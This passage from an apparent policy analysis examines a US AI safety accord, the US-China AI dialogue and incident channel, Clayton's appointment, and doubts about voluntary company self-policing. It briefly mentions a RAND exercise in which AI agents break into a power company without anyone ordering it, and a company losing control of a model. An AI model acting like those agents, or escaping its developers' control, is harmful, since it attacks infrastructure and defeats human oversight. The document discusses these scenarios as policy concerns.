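Days before the accord, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI and agreed that safeguards were needed. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that after their summit, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the American name again doesn't show that the two governments are discussing ASI.

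A channel for incidents could help with the problem in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, where the players did not know who was behind an attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Washington could quickly say that nobody had ordered it. Chinese officials would need a reason to believe them, and the most convincing evidence would be detailed records of how the agents worked. Clayton wants to keep that kind of information from Chinese spies, so the channel will probably work best for incidents that both sides can observe directly.

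### Why an intelligence chief?

The White House may have appointed Clayton because it now considers AI a top security matter. Eastern Eye wrote that choosing him gave Trump's AI policy "a strong national security dimension". Trump could have chosen his science adviser, or the commerce secretary, whose department tests frontier models and had restricted two of them in June. Instead, he chose the official who coordinates the intelligence agencies, made a Pentagon under secretary responsible for the warning system, and brought in the national cyber director. He would have been less likely to pick these people if he had thought of AI mainly as a commercial matter.

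The other explanation is that Trump wanted Clayton himself, whatever post he held. Clayton had been intelligence director for only about two months. Before that he was a US attorney, and from 2017 to 2020, during Trump's first term, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. He had no obvious reputation as an AI expert before he became intelligence director. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes someone who called him "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts" and said this was why he was so valued.

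His experience at the SEC is also closely relevant to the accord. Companies listed on the American stock market already have internal controls over their accounts, outside auditors who check the accounts, and a board committee that supervises the auditors. Under the accord, companies have promised to apply much the same arrangement to AI models. A former head of the SEC would be a natural choice to oversee it, whatever his current job.

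The other appointments also suggest that Trump chose the leaders more for who they are than for the offices they hold. Kupor leads the work on critical infrastructure, although his agency deals with federal employees. CISA, the agency that normally protects infrastructure, is not represented among the four leaders, and neither is the NSA or the CIA. If the White House had wanted the intelligence community's judgement on AI, it could have given the NSA and CIA a visible part in the risk study.

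The two explanations are compatible, and Trump may have liked that someone he trusted also had access to secret intelligence. But Clayton's background explains more of the details, so his title is only weak evidence that the intelligence agencies are alarmed. If he left ODNI, it would be informative to see whether the task force stayed with the office or went with him.

### Arguments over self-policing

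Trump's main argument for a voluntary approach is that regulation would hinder the United States in competing with China. The voluntary approach has also been quick, with the companies agreeing on dates for auditors and controls nine weeks after signing the accord. Congress would probably have needed much longer to pass a law. According to Gold, Clayton has received "mostly positive marks" in Washington for a task force that focuses on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The Mint article called his remit "a fine starting place", though partly because the government had done so little before.

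Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. This could give the promises some force without new legislation, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one might be in legal trouble. But existing law is less useful against a company that keeps its promises and still loses control of a model, since it may not have deceived anyone.

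One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was cautious from the start. He said at the White House that AI has "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". Eastern Eye reported that David Robinson, a former safety leader at OpenAI, called the company's culture "broken" after leaving and said it was not moving carefully enough as it raced to launch new systems. If he is right, an internal team will have trouble slowing a release that senior managers want. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, has argued that society will have to accept some risk in return for the benefits of AI. Many people would agree in principle, but the accord gives the companies that earn money from AI a large say in how much risk is acceptable.

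An SEC chairman can rely on laws that require audits and punish false accounts. Clayton has similar arrangements under the accord, but without those laws. Each AI company hires its own auditor, and auditors have few settled standards for checking AI. The public statements about the accord mention no penalty for missing a deadline, and the promise about board committees is only an aim.

The timetable makes enforcement even harder. The board committees may not meet until 31 January, which is either one day or 12 days before the task force's 120 days end, depending on the count used. Unless Trump extends it, the task force will have almost no time to find out whether the controls work. Further pressure may come from Congress, where Engadget expects the newly elected Democratic majorities to investigate what the companies have done over the past two years.
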